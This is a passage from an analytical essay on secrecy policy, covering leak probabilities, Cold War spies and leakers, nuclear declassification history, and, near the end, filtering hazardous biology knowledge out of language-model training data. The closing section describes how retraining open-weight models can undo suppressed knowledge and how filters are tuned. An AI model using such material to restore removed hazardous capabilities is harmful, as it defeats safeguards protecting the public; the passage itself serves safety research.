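The claim about the number of people who know a secret is easier to make precise. Let *p* be the chance that any one holder leaks the secret in a given year, *n* the number of holders and *t* the number of years. If the holders act independently, the chance that the secret survives is

(1 − *p*)ⁿᵗ

Suppose that each holder of a secret has a 0.01 percent chance of leaking it in a year, and that the secret needs to last five years, about as long as the Seitz task force expected tightly controlled technical information to stay secret. The chance that it survives is about 95 percent with 100 holders and 61 percent with 1,000. With 10,000 holders it is below 1 percent, even though nearly all of them are trustworthy, because a single leak exposes the secret.

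The risk to a secret depends on how many people can reach it, which may be far fewer than the number with clearances. If an agency classifies a million more routine documents and clears 10,000 more clerks to handle them, a secret known to 100 weapons designers is just as safe as before if the clerks can't reach it. A large volume of secrets threatens the designers' secret only indirectly. The agency might store everything on one network that the clerks can search, which raises *n*. Or its investigators might have so many people to vet that they miss warning signs among the designers, which raises *p*. If *p* doubled to 0.02 percent, the secret's chance of surviving five years would fall from 95 percent to 90 percent.

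A government with many core secrets should expect to lose some of them, even if only a small group knows each one. Suppose a government has fifty core secrets, each known to a different 100 people. Each has a 95 percent chance of staying secret for five years, but the chance that all fifty do is only about 8 percent.

### Spies inside small circles

The wartime atomic bomb project was one of the most tightly held secrets of its time, but Fuchs, the young physicist Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass all passed information from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. Fuchs described the plutonium bomb in detail before its first test in July 1945, and Soviet scientists copied the design for their first bomb in 1949. Fuchs and Hall acted mainly from political conviction. There is no sign that seeing too many trivial documents marked secret had made them careless, and releasing harmless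 documents elsewhere in the government would not have stopped them.

The case fits the claim about barriers much better. Harry Truman learned the details of the atomic bomb project only after he became president in April 1945, although Soviet intelligence had been receiving reports on Allied bomb research since 1941. The Soviets also knew about the VENONA decoding project before the CIA did. But these cases are well known because the spies succeeded. Germany and Japan, which had far fewer sympathisers among the scientists, seem to have learned almost nothing important about the bomb, so General Groves's barriers probably did stop some enemies.

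Aldrich Ames also betrayed secrets from inside a small group. In 1983 the CIA put him in charge of counterintelligence for its Soviet operations, where he reviewed whether the agency's Soviet agents were genuine and whether anyone had exposed them. In 1985 he began selling secrets to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. He later admitted betraying "virtually all Soviet agents" known to him, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994). The Los Angeles Times' *Underlining a Monumental CIA Snafu* put the toll at ten or more dead sources and over a hundred compromised operations.

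Investigators listed about 200 CIA employees who had access to the cases that Aldrich Ames betrayed. If each person who knows a secret has a 0.01 percent chance of leaking it each year, a secret known to 200 people has about a 90 percent chance of staying secret for five years. The CIA could have improved those odds by letting fewer people see the files, but Ames would probably still have been one of them, because checking on Soviet agents was his job.

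Aldrich Ames's conduct should have worried the CIA. He drank heavily, and in 1976 he left a briefcase of classified papers on a subway train. After he began spying, he paid cash for a $540,000 house on a salary of less than $70,000. He also carried five to seven pounds of secret messages out of headquarters in plastic bags. According to the Senate committee's review, quoted in ClearanceJobs' *Lessons from Aldrich Ames* (2022), he knew that the CIA no longer examined packages that employees took out. Complacency is a better explanation for these failures than overload, because asking how a colleague could afford his house takes very little time, although an agency with fewer trivial secrets might have had more time for such checks.

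After the CIA lost many of its agents in 1985 and 1986, it confined new Soviet cases to a much smaller group of staff, and the new agents mostly survived. This is some evidence that sharing secrets with fewer people helps protect them, but it isn't conclusive, because the CIA had also posted Ames to Rome in 1986, which reduced what he could see.

The Moynihan Commission said that the main threat came from trusted insiders who already held clearances and only later decided to spy. If so, reducing the number of other secrets cannot by itself protect the important ones, because the people most able to betray them are those who need to know them. Less secrecy would help only if agencies used the money and time they saved to watch those people more closely.

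### Manning, Snowden and Teixeira

Three later leakers were among a very large number of people with clearances, and most of the material they took was unnecessary for their jobs.

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks more than 700,000 documents, including about 250,000 State Department cables. More than four million people had clearances at the time, and several hundred thousand people could use the military network that held the cables. Only about 6 percent of the cables were Secret, none was Top Secret, and more than half were not classified at all. The network therefore failed to protect its real secrets from one junior analyst, but she could not reach more sensitive information that the government kept elsewhere.

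Edward Snowden gave journalists Top Secret files about American surveillance in 2013. About five million people had clearances at the time, including around 1.4 million at the Top Secret level. Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, had worked as a system administrator with unusually wide access to the agency's networks. The agency's director responded by announcing plans to cut the number of system administrators by 90 percent, an attempt to reduce the number of people with access to secrets without reducing the number of secrets.

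Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted intelligence about the war in Ukraine and other subjects in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. He was one of roughly four million people who had clearances at the time. His supervisors had caught him looking at intelligence that had nothing to do with his job, but they let him keep his access.

These cases are strong evidence that giving too many people access to a secret endangers it. They also suggest that very few people leak on this scale. Suppose that ten people did so between 2010 and 2023, which allows for others besides these three. With an average of about 4.5 million cleared people over those fourteen years, the rate would be one leaker a year for every 6.3 million. At that rate, a secret available to 1,000 people would have about a 0.1 percent chance of being exposed by such a leak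 within five years, while one on a network with a million users would have about a 55 percent chance. The estimate leaves out undetected spies and officials who leak a single document, so the total risk is higher.

The three cases provide less evidence about respect for markings. Soldiers in Manning's unit kept music, films and games on the classified network, and she carried files out on a disc that looked like a music CD. That carelessness fits Stewart's warning. But Manning and Snowden said they wanted the public to debate war and surveillance, and Teixeira apparently wanted to impress his friends. Overclassification could still have contributed to Manning's and Snowden's leaks, since people may be more willing to leak if they believe the government hides things the public ought to know.

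### What the barriers stopped before September 11

The 9/11 Commission provides the best evidence that barriers to sharing information obstruct colleagues. In August 2001 the FBI learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a future hijacker, was in the United States. An experienced criminal investigator in New York wanted to join the search for him, but an FBI analyst would not allow it. The reports on Mihdhar came from the National Security Agency and carried warnings not to share them without the Justice Department's permission. The investigator replied that "someday someone will die" because of such decisions.

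The warnings should not have been on those reports. They were meant for reports that drew on a few surveillance operations, but the agency found it so complicated to identify those reports that it put the warnings on everything it wrote about Bin Laden. The agency had also approved sharing the Mihdhar information with criminal investigators the day before the analyst's refusal, and the 9/11 Commission found no legal reason to withhold it. The FBI instead gave the search to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead and had thirty days to begin. The commission thought that a bigger and very different effort might have found Mihdhar and another hijacker, though the investigators would still have needed luck.

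This is closely related to overclassification. An agency marked everything because that was easier than identifying what needed protection, and colleagues obeyed markings that should not have been there. The analyst took the markings too seriously, whereas Stewart feared that people would disregard them.

The FBI's handling of the Zacarias Moussaoui case is weaker evidence. Immigration officers in Minnesota arrested him in mid-August 2001 for overstaying his visa. He had aroused suspicion by training on a Boeing 747 simulator despite knowing little about flying, and the local FBI agent thought he might be planning to hijack an aircraft. FBI headquarters would not let the Minnesota office send its full report to the Federal Aviation Administration, and left the agent's suspicion out of the summary it sent to other agencies.

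The commission wrote that publicity about Moussaoui's arrest and a possible hijacking "might have derailed the plot". It relied on Ramzi Binalshibh, a captured conspirator, who told interrogators that the plot's leader, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, would have cancelled the attacks if he had known of the arrest. This is weak evidence, because it is a prisoner's account of what someone else would have done. The agent also told the local aviation office about the case in person, and the aviation authorities seem to have taken no action. Officials at FBI headquarters did not believe that Moussaoui was about to attack, so they would have had little reason to publicise his arrest even if no rule had discouraged sharing information.

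After the attacks, agencies came under pressure to share more, and the State Department made its cables available on the network from which Manning later copied them. Sharing a secret with more colleagues lowers the barriers but raises *n*. Declassifying harmless information avoids this problem because nobody can leak what is already public. For information that really is sensitive, the commission proposed that agencies write reports in the most shareable form they could and keep the details of sources and methods separate. The investigator in New York could then have learned that Mihdhar was in the country without learning how the National Security Agency had traced him.

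## Attempts to classify narrowly and the arguments for wider limits

The 9/11 Commission's proposal works only if someone can decide which details of a report need protection. American scientists and officials have worked on this problem longest in the case of nuclear information, and physicists began before the government had any nuclear secrets.

### Graphite and the silent journals

In 1939 a few physicists in the United States realised that an atomic bomb might be possible and asked their colleagues to stop publishing research on fission. Their first attempt failed, but a second, begun late that year, had succeeded by mid-1940, according to *Declassifying Classified Information*, a chapter of a handbook for classification staff. The scientists acted on their own because the armed forces said they had no interest in controlling the information.

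The results they withheld included a carbon measurement that Fermi's group at Columbia made in 1940, using graphite. Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi not to publish it. Early in 1941, Walther Bothe made a faulty measurement in Heidelberg, probably because his graphite was impure, and the Columbia result could have exposed the mistake. The German project then relied on heavy water, most of which came from one plant in Norway that the Allies later sabotaged and bombed.

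Historians disagree about how much the secrecy slowed the German project. Older accounts treat Bothe's error as a turning point. Mark Walker has argued that the German army's scientists knew that purer graphite might work but thought it would cost too much. If so, they already knew part of what was in the American paper, though reading it might have convinced them that the expense was worthwhile. Publication probably would not have given Germany a bomb, because in 1942 the German authorities decided against the huge industrial effort a bomb required. Still, withholding the measurement may have delayed a rival, and it hardly slowed American work because the Americans who most needed the measurement already had it.

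The same silence also alerted a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, to the American work. In 1940 he had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without an outside trigger. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and hardly anything on fission from the leading Americans in the field. He concluded that they were working on it in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

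His reasoning was sound. Suppose he had thought there was a 20 percent chance that the Americans had a secret program. Suppose also that the journals had a 90 percent chance of going quiet if there was one, and a 10 percent chance if there wasn't. Once he saw the silence, he should have raised his estimate to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69 percent

The letter may not have mattered much, because Soviet spies had been reporting on Allied research since 1941. But Flerov had no access to those reports and worked out the secret from journals in a library.

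Under the physicists' agreement, nobody in Germany could tell that one measurement was missing, but Flerov noticed that the whole subject of fission had disappeared from publication. The Americans might have hidden their program better by continuing to publish harmless papers on fission and withholding only the few results that mattered.

### The Smyth Report and the Tolman Committee

The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the most important secret, that an atomic bomb would work. A few days later the War Department published a general history of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. Officials had been planning the release since early 1944. They expected that publishing some facts would make the rest easier to protect, because staff would know exactly what they could discuss.

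A fact could appear in the Smyth Report only if it passed three tests:

- It was important for understanding the project as a whole, or was of real interest and use to scientists.
- Competent scientists generally knew it, or could deduce it from what they knew and the fact that the project had succeeded.
- It had no real bearing on making bombs, or a small group of competent scientists could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. The group could have fifteen members, of whom no more than five were senior.

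The last test was a way to estimate how long secrecy could delay a rival. If fifteen people at a college could find a fact within a year, a determined government would probably need less time, and hiding the fact would gain little. The report was still useful to other countries, and Soviet publishers printed a translation within months. The project's leaders had expected something like this and judged that the benefits were greater.

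Scientists wanted to publish much more, and contractors pressed the Army to release their wartime reports. In November 1945 General Groves asked his scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, to draft a policy. According to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a history from OSTI, the Energy Department's technical information office, Tolman's committee included Robert Oppenheimer, Ernest Lawrence and Harold Urey. The committee doubted the long-term value of secrecy but accepted that the government would keep some secrets.

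The committee weighed reasons for and against releasing information. The reasons for release included advancing science and technology, both military and civilian, and the fact that outsiders already knew something or could easily find it out. The reasons against were harm to military security, to America's position in international talks and to its patents. The committee then sorted the project's work, subject by subject, into three classes.

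| Class | What it covered | When to release it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Basic science with little direct use in production or weapons | Immediately |
| II | Science and technology of great peacetime value that also bore on production or weapons | When war seemed unlikely enough |
| III | Information of immediate military use and little scientific value, such as the size of the stockpile | After a real reduction in the threat of atomic war |

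The second class was the hardest to judge. *Declassifying Classified Information* interprets the committee's standard as keeping information secret even when the risks and benefits were about equal. But the committee also expected its judgments to change as general knowledge grew and the international situation shifted, so a fact in this class could later become public without anyone admitting a mistake.

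President Truman approved the first declassification guides in March 1946. By the end of the year the reviewers had released about 500 documents, which many scientists outside the project dismissed as insignificant. OSTI replies that the reviewers had spent much of their time studying complicated subjects and writing detailed guides. That is fair, but it also shows that setting narrow limits takes a lot of skilled work, whereas classifying a whole subject takes almost none.

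The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then made release harder. The five members of the new Atomic Energy Commission had to approve the declassification of Restricted Data, and could do so only if publication would not adversely affect the country's defence and security. They released relatively little. In 1954 Congress relaxed the standard to "without undue risk", partly to encourage civilian uses of atomic energy.

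By 1950 Smyth was a commissioner, and the commission had decided to keep weapons information secret and to leave basic science open unless it bore directly on weapons. For most information in between, it asked whether release would help the American program more than an enemy's. This test resembles the comparison in the formula for lead time.

### High fences around narrow areas

In December 1993 Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, announced that her department would "lift the veil of Cold War secrecy". She asked the National Academy of Sciences to review how the department classified information. The National Research Council's resulting report, *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995), recommended "high fences around narrow areas", meaning strict security for a few sharply defined subjects and little or none for everything else.

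The council proposed that officials classify information only if the damage from disclosure clearly outweighed both the public interest in it and the cost of keeping it secret. In the classifier's formula, this is *p* × *D* > *C*, where *C* is the full cost. The National Research Council also wanted to reverse the burden of proof for nuclear information, making it open unless someone could identify a reason for secrecy.

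The department had already declared all its information on environment, safety and health unclassified in principle and published a list of every American nuclear test. But it had released the explosive power only of tests before 1962, because the Defense Department had not agreed to release the later figures. The council thought the department should continue to protect information on weapon design and the production of nuclear materials, but admitted that the proper scope of that protection was "difficult to define". This is the main weakness of its advice, because the limits are harder to agree on than the principle of strictly protecting a narrow area, which nearly everyone can support.

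Changing the rules would not by itself open the files either. Many documents on safety remained closed because they also contained other secrets. The department estimated, very roughly, that it held 280 million classified pages, and the council calculated that reviewing them would take almost 9,000 person-years. That is about 130 pages per reviewer per working day. Meanwhile, the department was creating new classified documents faster than it released old ones.

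### The Fundamental Classification Policy Review

In February 1995 the Department of Energy asked Albert Narath, the president of Sandia National Laboratories, to lead a review of everything it kept secret. In his appointment letter, which is in the department's *Appendix A to the Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997), the department called this the first comprehensive review since Tolman's. Seven working groups went through more than 50 headquarters classification guides. The members all held clearances, but they also took comments from the public, and the commenters mostly agreed that critical weapon designs should stay secret.

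The central test in the Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) was that classification must rest on "explainable judgments of identifiable risk to national security and no other reason". Until then the department had tried to balance security against civilian uses of atomic energy, public health and commercial benefit. Narath's group thought it would be clearer to ask first whether officials could identify a real risk and explain it. It kept an explicit balancing rule for health and safety information, which officials should classify only when security clearly outweighed the public's need to know.

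The group also considered whether secrecy could work at all, which depends on what kind of information it is:

- **Plans and decisions.** A rival can't discover a shipping date by experiment, so good security can protect it completely. The secret often expires once the ship has sailed.
- **Facts of nature.** Any skilled investigator may find these independently. Secrecy can only delay them, although the delay may be long if the experiment is very hard to repeat.
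- **Techniques.** There may be several ways to do the same job, so a rival could miss a particular method for years or find a different one quickly.

This supports the Seitz task force's advice to protect design and production rather than basic science. It also helps explain the review's judgment that classification could delay a country's first nuclear weapon but not prevent it.

The group recommended opening 62 topics and protecting 137 others more strictly. It kept most information on weapon design, test performance and weaknesses in American weapons secret. The counts are a poor measure of how much would change, because one topic might cover a single number and another a whole field. Outsiders could not check the choices because both lists were classified.

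One finding is good evidence that wide secrecy leaves core secrets poorly protected. Defense Department staff with clearances based only on a basic records check could get access to most of the 137 topics. The department had classified an enormous amount of information without reserving its strictest checks for the most dangerous secrets. The group expected that, with fewer secrets to protect and fewer people needing access after the Cold War, the department could afford better security for those that remained.

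The group wanted Congress to change the law so that nuclear information would be secret only if the energy secretary designated it. Congress has not done so. The Openness Advisory Panel's *Responsible Openness* (1997) supported the change and urged the department to revise its guides wherever other agencies had agreed to a release. The panel, which advised the department from outside, also praised Narath's review, but he was one of its members, so the praise was not entirely independent.

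### Inertial fusion

One field the department did reopen was inertial confinement fusion. Researchers use lasers or other beams to compress and heat a tiny capsule of fuel so quickly that it fuses before it can fly apart. The method might one day generate electricity, but some of its physics overlaps with that of nuclear weapons, so the government kept much of the research secret for 35 years after opening magnetic fusion.

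The secrecy covered private work too. In the late 1960s the physicist Keith Brueckner developed ideas for laser fusion while working with a company called KMS. The company was willing to pay for the research itself, but the Atomic Energy Commission treated the ideas as Restricted Data, and KMS needed the commission's agreement to continue.

In 1972 scientists at Livermore published the general idea of compressing fuel with lasers, but an important approach called indirect drive stayed largely secret. Researchers in Japan and Germany published related work. American scientists with clearances could read these papers but often could not say publicly whether the findings were correct. By then, secrecy did little to delay capable foreign laboratories, and it kept most American university physicists from contributing.

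O'Leary's December 1993 announcement included what the Department of Energy later called "key information about fusion energy". The department declassified most of the physics of capsules for laboratory experiments but kept secret the details that bore more directly on weapons. In 1995 John Lindl of Livermore published a long review of indirect drive, which let physicists without clearances examine decades of work. University researchers could also plan experiments without first asking whether they could legally discuss the subject.

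In December 2022 Livermore's National Ignition Facility produced more energy from fusion than its lasers had delivered to the target. The government had spent billions of dollars on the facility, mainly to help maintain its weapons without test explosions, and Livermore had worked on the method in secret for decades, so the result cannot be credited to declassification. But the case suggests that officials can divide a sensitive field, opening the part that others are already discovering and protecting the part closest to weapons. No public evidence shows that the 1993 release helped anyone build a bomb, although such help would probably remain secret.

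### Narrower categories and the people who apply them

The Moynihan Commission warned against treating narrower categories as a "silver bullet". Successive presidents had rewritten the list of subjects that officials could classify, but the commission found only slight differences between the lists from 1978 onwards. The group that drafted Clinton's order had tried to narrow the categories but could not agree on how to do it. Categories also have to be broad enough to serve agencies that do different kinds of work.

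The commission proposed adding a threshold of harm to some categories. For example, the existing rules let officials consider classifying any information about foreign relations, but under the proposal it would be eligible only if disclosure would impair those relations.

The warning is right about the executive order, because officials who classify out of habit will do so under almost any definition. It applies less to a detailed guide that names specific subjects. If the guide lists a measurement as open, an employee who marks it secret has made an obvious mistake, and a colleague can point it out. Even so, the National Research Council thought new rules would do little unless the department also changed its incentives, for example by counting openness in performance reviews.

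### Harmless pieces and harmful wholes

Combest's warning about patterns in released documents is also an argument for wider limits, because even a well-written guide may omit a fact that is dangerous only when combined with others. Twenty harmless facts form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and nobody has time to examine every combination.

The government made this argument in court in 1979, when it tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The writer, Howard Morland, had little scientific training and no clearance, and said he had assembled his account from public sources and interviews. A judge temporarily blocked publication, but the government dropped the case that September after a newspaper printed similar material. The case shows that an outsider can piece together something the government considers very sensitive, even under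 the Atomic Energy Act, which set about the widest limits in American law.

Official documents can also help a reader choose between pieces of information that are already public. If books and articles give five different answers to a technical question, a weapons designer who finds one of them in a government report knows which to trust. The department may therefore refuse to confirm a fact that has already appeared in a newspaper. The National Research Council concluded that public availability should count heavily in favour of declassification but should not decide the matter.

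Withholding just one of the pieces needed for a harmful result, as one reply proposes, may not be enough, because a rival could find that piece independently. Suppose the rival has an independent 50 percent chance of finding each withheld piece. The rival's chance of completing the set is then 50 percent if officials withhold one piece and 12.5 percent if they withhold three. Wider secrecy therefore adds protection when officials don't know which piece will be hardest to find.

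The calculation also shows how to limit the harm from secrecy. Withholding a piece with only a 10 percent chance of independent discovery gives more protection than withholding all three of the others. Officials should start with pieces that are hard to discover and have few other uses, and withhold more easily discovered ones only if that doesn't give enough protection. They must also be able to describe, at least to a cleared reviewer, the harmful result they are trying to prevent. Without this requirement, the argument would justify classifying almost everything, because almost any fact could contribute to some unknown danger.

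### Releases that cannot be undone

An agency can release a secret fact later, but it can't undo publication. This is a good reason to wait even when the expected benefit of release is greater than the expected harm.

Suppose that a set of measurements would be useful to civilian engineers for ten years and be worth 10 units in each of them. There is a 5 percent chance that the measurements would also help someone cause 1,000 units of damage. Releasing them now has an expected value of

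100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 50

If a year's study would show for certain whether the measurements are dangerous, the agency could wait and release them only if they are safe. It would lose a year of benefits, but the expected value would rise to

0.95 × 90 = 85.5

The agency should wait, although immediate release also looked worthwhile. But if nobody studies the measurements during the year and the agency then releases them anyway, the expected value is only 90 − 50 = 40. With these figures, waiting is better than immediate release only if the agency has at least about a 22 percent chance of learning the answer.

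In practice many agencies delay release without learning anything more about the documents, as the Energy Department did with its backlog of stored pages. The years of research lost to secrecy can't be recovered either, since an engineer who retires before a report becomes public will never use it. The irreversibility of disclosure is therefore a strong argument for a short delay followed by a review, but a weak one for indefinite secrecy.

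The National Research Council thought that fear of making a permanent mistake led officials to classify too much. Narath's group wanted the energy secretary to be able to reclassify information after releasing it, because it thought this would make officials less timid about declassification. That power might help if few people had read a document, but it would do little once the document had been copied widely.

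Such a power can be misused. Burr (2006), in *How Many and Where Were the Nukes?*, documented how the government began in the 2000s to withhold the numbers of American missiles from the early Cold War, after decades of efforts to make them public. Because researchers still had the earlier publications, this made the government's archives less useful without restoring much secrecy.

### Facts that become more dangerous

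Officials may also release a fact before anyone knows how valuable it is. During the Cold War, old weapon designs seemed less important than new ones because the Soviet Union already had the technology. By the 1990s the government worried more about smaller states and terrorist groups, which might find a simple old design more useful than an advanced one they could not build. The Openness Advisory Panel, which strongly favoured openness, agreed that information about weapon design does not lose its value with age.

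This is a serious objection to declassifying technical information automatically after a fixed time. If officials had released the old designs in 1980 because the Soviet Union no longer needed them, they would have regretted it fifteen years later.

But a fact can also lose value. The same change in threats made the size of American nuclear stocks less sensitive, since no new nuclear state could use the figure as Soviet war planners might have. Scientists also can't predict who will make good use of a result, just as officials can't predict who will misuse it. These uncertainties cancel out only if the possible harm and benefit are about the same size. The harm could be far larger than the benefit for weapon designs, which justifies keeping them secret, but there is no particular reason to expect this for most basic science.

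The discovery of fission is the hardest case for that last claim. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published their evidence in January 1939 after doing basic chemistry with no military purpose. Within weeks, physicists in several countries were thinking about bombs. To stop that paper in advance, a reviewer would have needed a rule that covered much of nuclear physics and chemistry and applied in every country with a good laboratory.

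### Nuclear secrets released by mistake

Clinton's 1995 order made agencies declassify old records far faster. Nuclear information was exempt, but reviewers outside the Energy Department did not always recognise it. In October 1998 Congress ordered the department to report on any nuclear secrets that had been released by mistake.

The Department of Energy's *Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (1999) was alarming. Department staff had audited about 948,000 pages and found improperly released documents totaling about 14,890 pages. Some concerned weapon design and tests, and others the places where the United States had once stored its weapons. None came from the Energy Department's own releases. Agencies had declassified two of the collections before the order took effect, so it was not responsible for all of the improper releases.

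Later audits found much less. The table gives the results of five Department of Energy reports, including the *Second Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (1999) and the *Twenty-Fifth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2007). The figures for the twenty-second report come from Aftergood's *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* (2006).

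| Report | Pages examined | Classified pages found | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, August 1999 | 948,000 | Documents totalling 14,890 pages | At most 1 in 64 |
| Second, December 1999 | 52 million | 40 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Nineteenth, November 2005 | 150,000 | 115 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Twenty-second, August 2006 | 465,000 | 736 | 1 in 630 |
| Twenty-fifth, May 2007 | 4 million | 1,193 | 1 in 3,400 |

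The rates vary so much because each audit covered different files, so they don't form a trend, and none of them applies to declassified records in general. The first figure probably also includes harmless pages in the affected documents. By the summer of 2006, the department had examined 204 million pages and found 2,766 documents with classified nuclear information, or about one document for every 74,000 pages.

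A low rate is only partly reassuring, because one page on weapon design could matter more than a thousand on old storage depots. In its first audit, the department found compelling evidence in only one case that a researcher had obtained and used the released information. That information concerned weapons stationed in a foreign country in the early 1950s, not weapon design. But the audit could have missed other uses, because a spy who copied a page from the archives would not cite it as a historian would.

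These mistakes are the best evidence for caution, because they happened and no one can be sure of the consequences. They count most heavily against hurried bulk release, which the National Research Council had rejected as too risky in 1995. They don't show that officials should classify more in the first place. Of the 515 documents in the twenty-fifth report, 307 had incorrect markings, which the Department of Energy thought might have contributed to their release. Reviewers also had to search for these secrets among hundreds of millions of pages, many of which had never needed protection. Clearer markings and fewer classified pages would have made the dangerous ones easier to find.

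Training seems a more direct remedy than wider secrecy. The Department of Energy (1999) told Congress that it had trained over 860 officials from other agencies within a year. Its auditors had also stopped the public release of about 2,250 documents. In Government Executive's *Energy Department reports on releases of nuclear information* (2002), Aftergood complained that the audits were blocking public access to records that might not deserve removal. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* (2006), he objected that the department seemed unwilling to accept any release, however old or harmless the information, even after one audit found an error rate below a thousandth of a percent.

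The audits had cost nearly $22 million by 2006, or almost $8,000 for each document they found. The expense would be easily justified for documents that might help someone build a nuclear weapon, but most of the material was less dangerous. Of the 1,193 classified pages in the twenty-fifth report, 854 mainly concerned the military use of weapons, including stockpile numbers and storage sites, and 339 contained Restricted Data, the category that covers weapon design. Burr found the search for design information understandable but thought the department should have used better guidelines and concentrated on what was truly sensitive.

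## How hazardous knowledge is removed from AI models and what broad removal costs

Keeping hazardous knowledge out of a language model is much like the work of the Energy Department's auditors, who searched declassified files for a few nuclear secrets. But the training text may run to hundreds of millions of documents, so software has to screen nearly all of them. A filter broad enough to catch most of the dangerous text will also delete some harmless text. Collateral loss is the harmless knowledge or ability the model loses as a result.

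Removal matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor requests and block dangerous answers, but someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without those safeguards. Teaching the model knowledge it never learned is harder than leaving out the safeguards.

### A public stand-in for dangerous knowledge

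Nobody can safely publish a list of the most dangerous facts in biology to test whether AI models know them. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead offers 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. It sorts knowledge into three levels. A model should keep general science, such as what mitochondria do, and should lack anything close to instructions for a weapon. The questions test the level in between, such as expert virology, on the theory that a model without this knowledge will also lack most of what is truly dangerous. Later experiments often use fewer questions. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), for example, reports about 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

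The benchmark therefore sets a fairly broad removal target. It covers viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genes into patients' cells. Li and colleagues recognised their value in gene therapy but thought the public would gain little from wide access to the information, though students of gene therapy might disagree. Li and colleagues also warned that removing knowledge of cybersecurity could harm defenders as much as attackers, and suggested giving approved professionals a model with nothing removed.

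Each question on the benchmark has four possible answers, so guessing gets about 25 percent right. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of the biology questions right. A low score is reasonable evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, but a model with a high score may still be unable to help build a weapon because it can't put the steps together.

### Filtering whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest public test of document filtering on this kind of knowledge. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained some models on all the text and others on a filtered version.

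The filter had two stages. A language model first drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subjects in the biology benchmark. Software then flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. About 92 percent of documents passed this check without further reading. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples judged whether each flagged document was really about the target subjects. Running it took less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model.

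O'Brien and colleagues tried the filter with and without the classifier on the more specialised text they used late in training. The word list alone removed 9.36 percent of these documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96 percent, clearing nearly half of the documents the word list had flagged. For the main stage of training, the researchers used the word list alone for both sets of filtered models, which removed 8.42 percent of the documents, because they preferred removing too much to removing too little.

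On a version of the biology test that hid the alternative answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated ability in tests of reading, common sense and 53 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. They also tested school and college biology, but left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap heavily with the removal target. That was reasonable for a test of unrelated knowledge, but virology is where collateral loss would be most likely to appear. The results are therefore much better evidence that broad filtering spares history or physics than that it spares closely related science.

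The filtered models withstood retraining on up to about 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after training. Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid the suppression but not the filtering. The protection is still modest in absolute terms, because the computing for such an attack is cheap. O'Brien and colleagues thought collecting suitable text would be a larger obstacle for an attacker, but they did not test how large.

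### What the last forty documents cost

Suppose that a developer has 1,000,000 biology documents, of which 1,000 are hazardous, and can set a filter in two ways.

| | Narrow setting | Broad setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents caught | 95% | 99% |
| Harmless documents flagged by mistake | 1% | 10% |
| Hazardous documents removed | 950 | 990 |
| Harmless documents removed | 9,990 | 99,900 |
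| Hazardous documents left | 50 | 10 |

The broad setting removes 40 more hazardous documents than the narrow setting, but it also deletes 89,910 more harmless ones, or about 2,250 for each additional hazardous one. The narrow setting deletes only about ten harmless documents for each hazardous one.

Even the narrow setting deletes far more harmless documents than hazardous ones, because hazardous documents are rare. If 200,000 of the documents were hazardous instead of 1,000, the same setting would remove 190,000 of them and only 8,000 harmless documents. A filter can therefore work well on a common subject and badly on a rare one, even when it is equally accurate on both.

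Using the broad setting to remove the last 40 documents is worthwhile only if a model trained on 50 such documents is considerably more dangerous than one trained on ten. Fifty scattered papers might teach a model very little. But models sometimes learn from very little material. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from short phrases in English documents. If a handful of documents is enough, the ten that remain under the broad setting may be enough too, in which case the developer will have removed a tenth of harmless biology for almost no benefit.

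The percentages also don't show which harmless documents the filter deletes. Most false alarms are documents that resemble the target. Suppose 20,000 of the harmless documents are about virology, and 8,000 of the narrow setting's 9,990 mistakes are among them. The filter would then delete 40 percent of harmless virology but only 1 percent of harmless biology overall, and the model's score on a general biology exam might not change.

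A second check can reduce the loss. Suppose the developer sends everything the broad setting flags to a second classifier, which confirms 96 percent of the hazardous documents and 5 percent of the harmless ones. Together the two checks remove about 950 hazardous documents, as many as the narrow setting, and 4,995 harmless ones, half as many as the narrow setting. The gain will be smaller if both checks tend to make the same mistakes.

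### Broad and narrow targets in protein models

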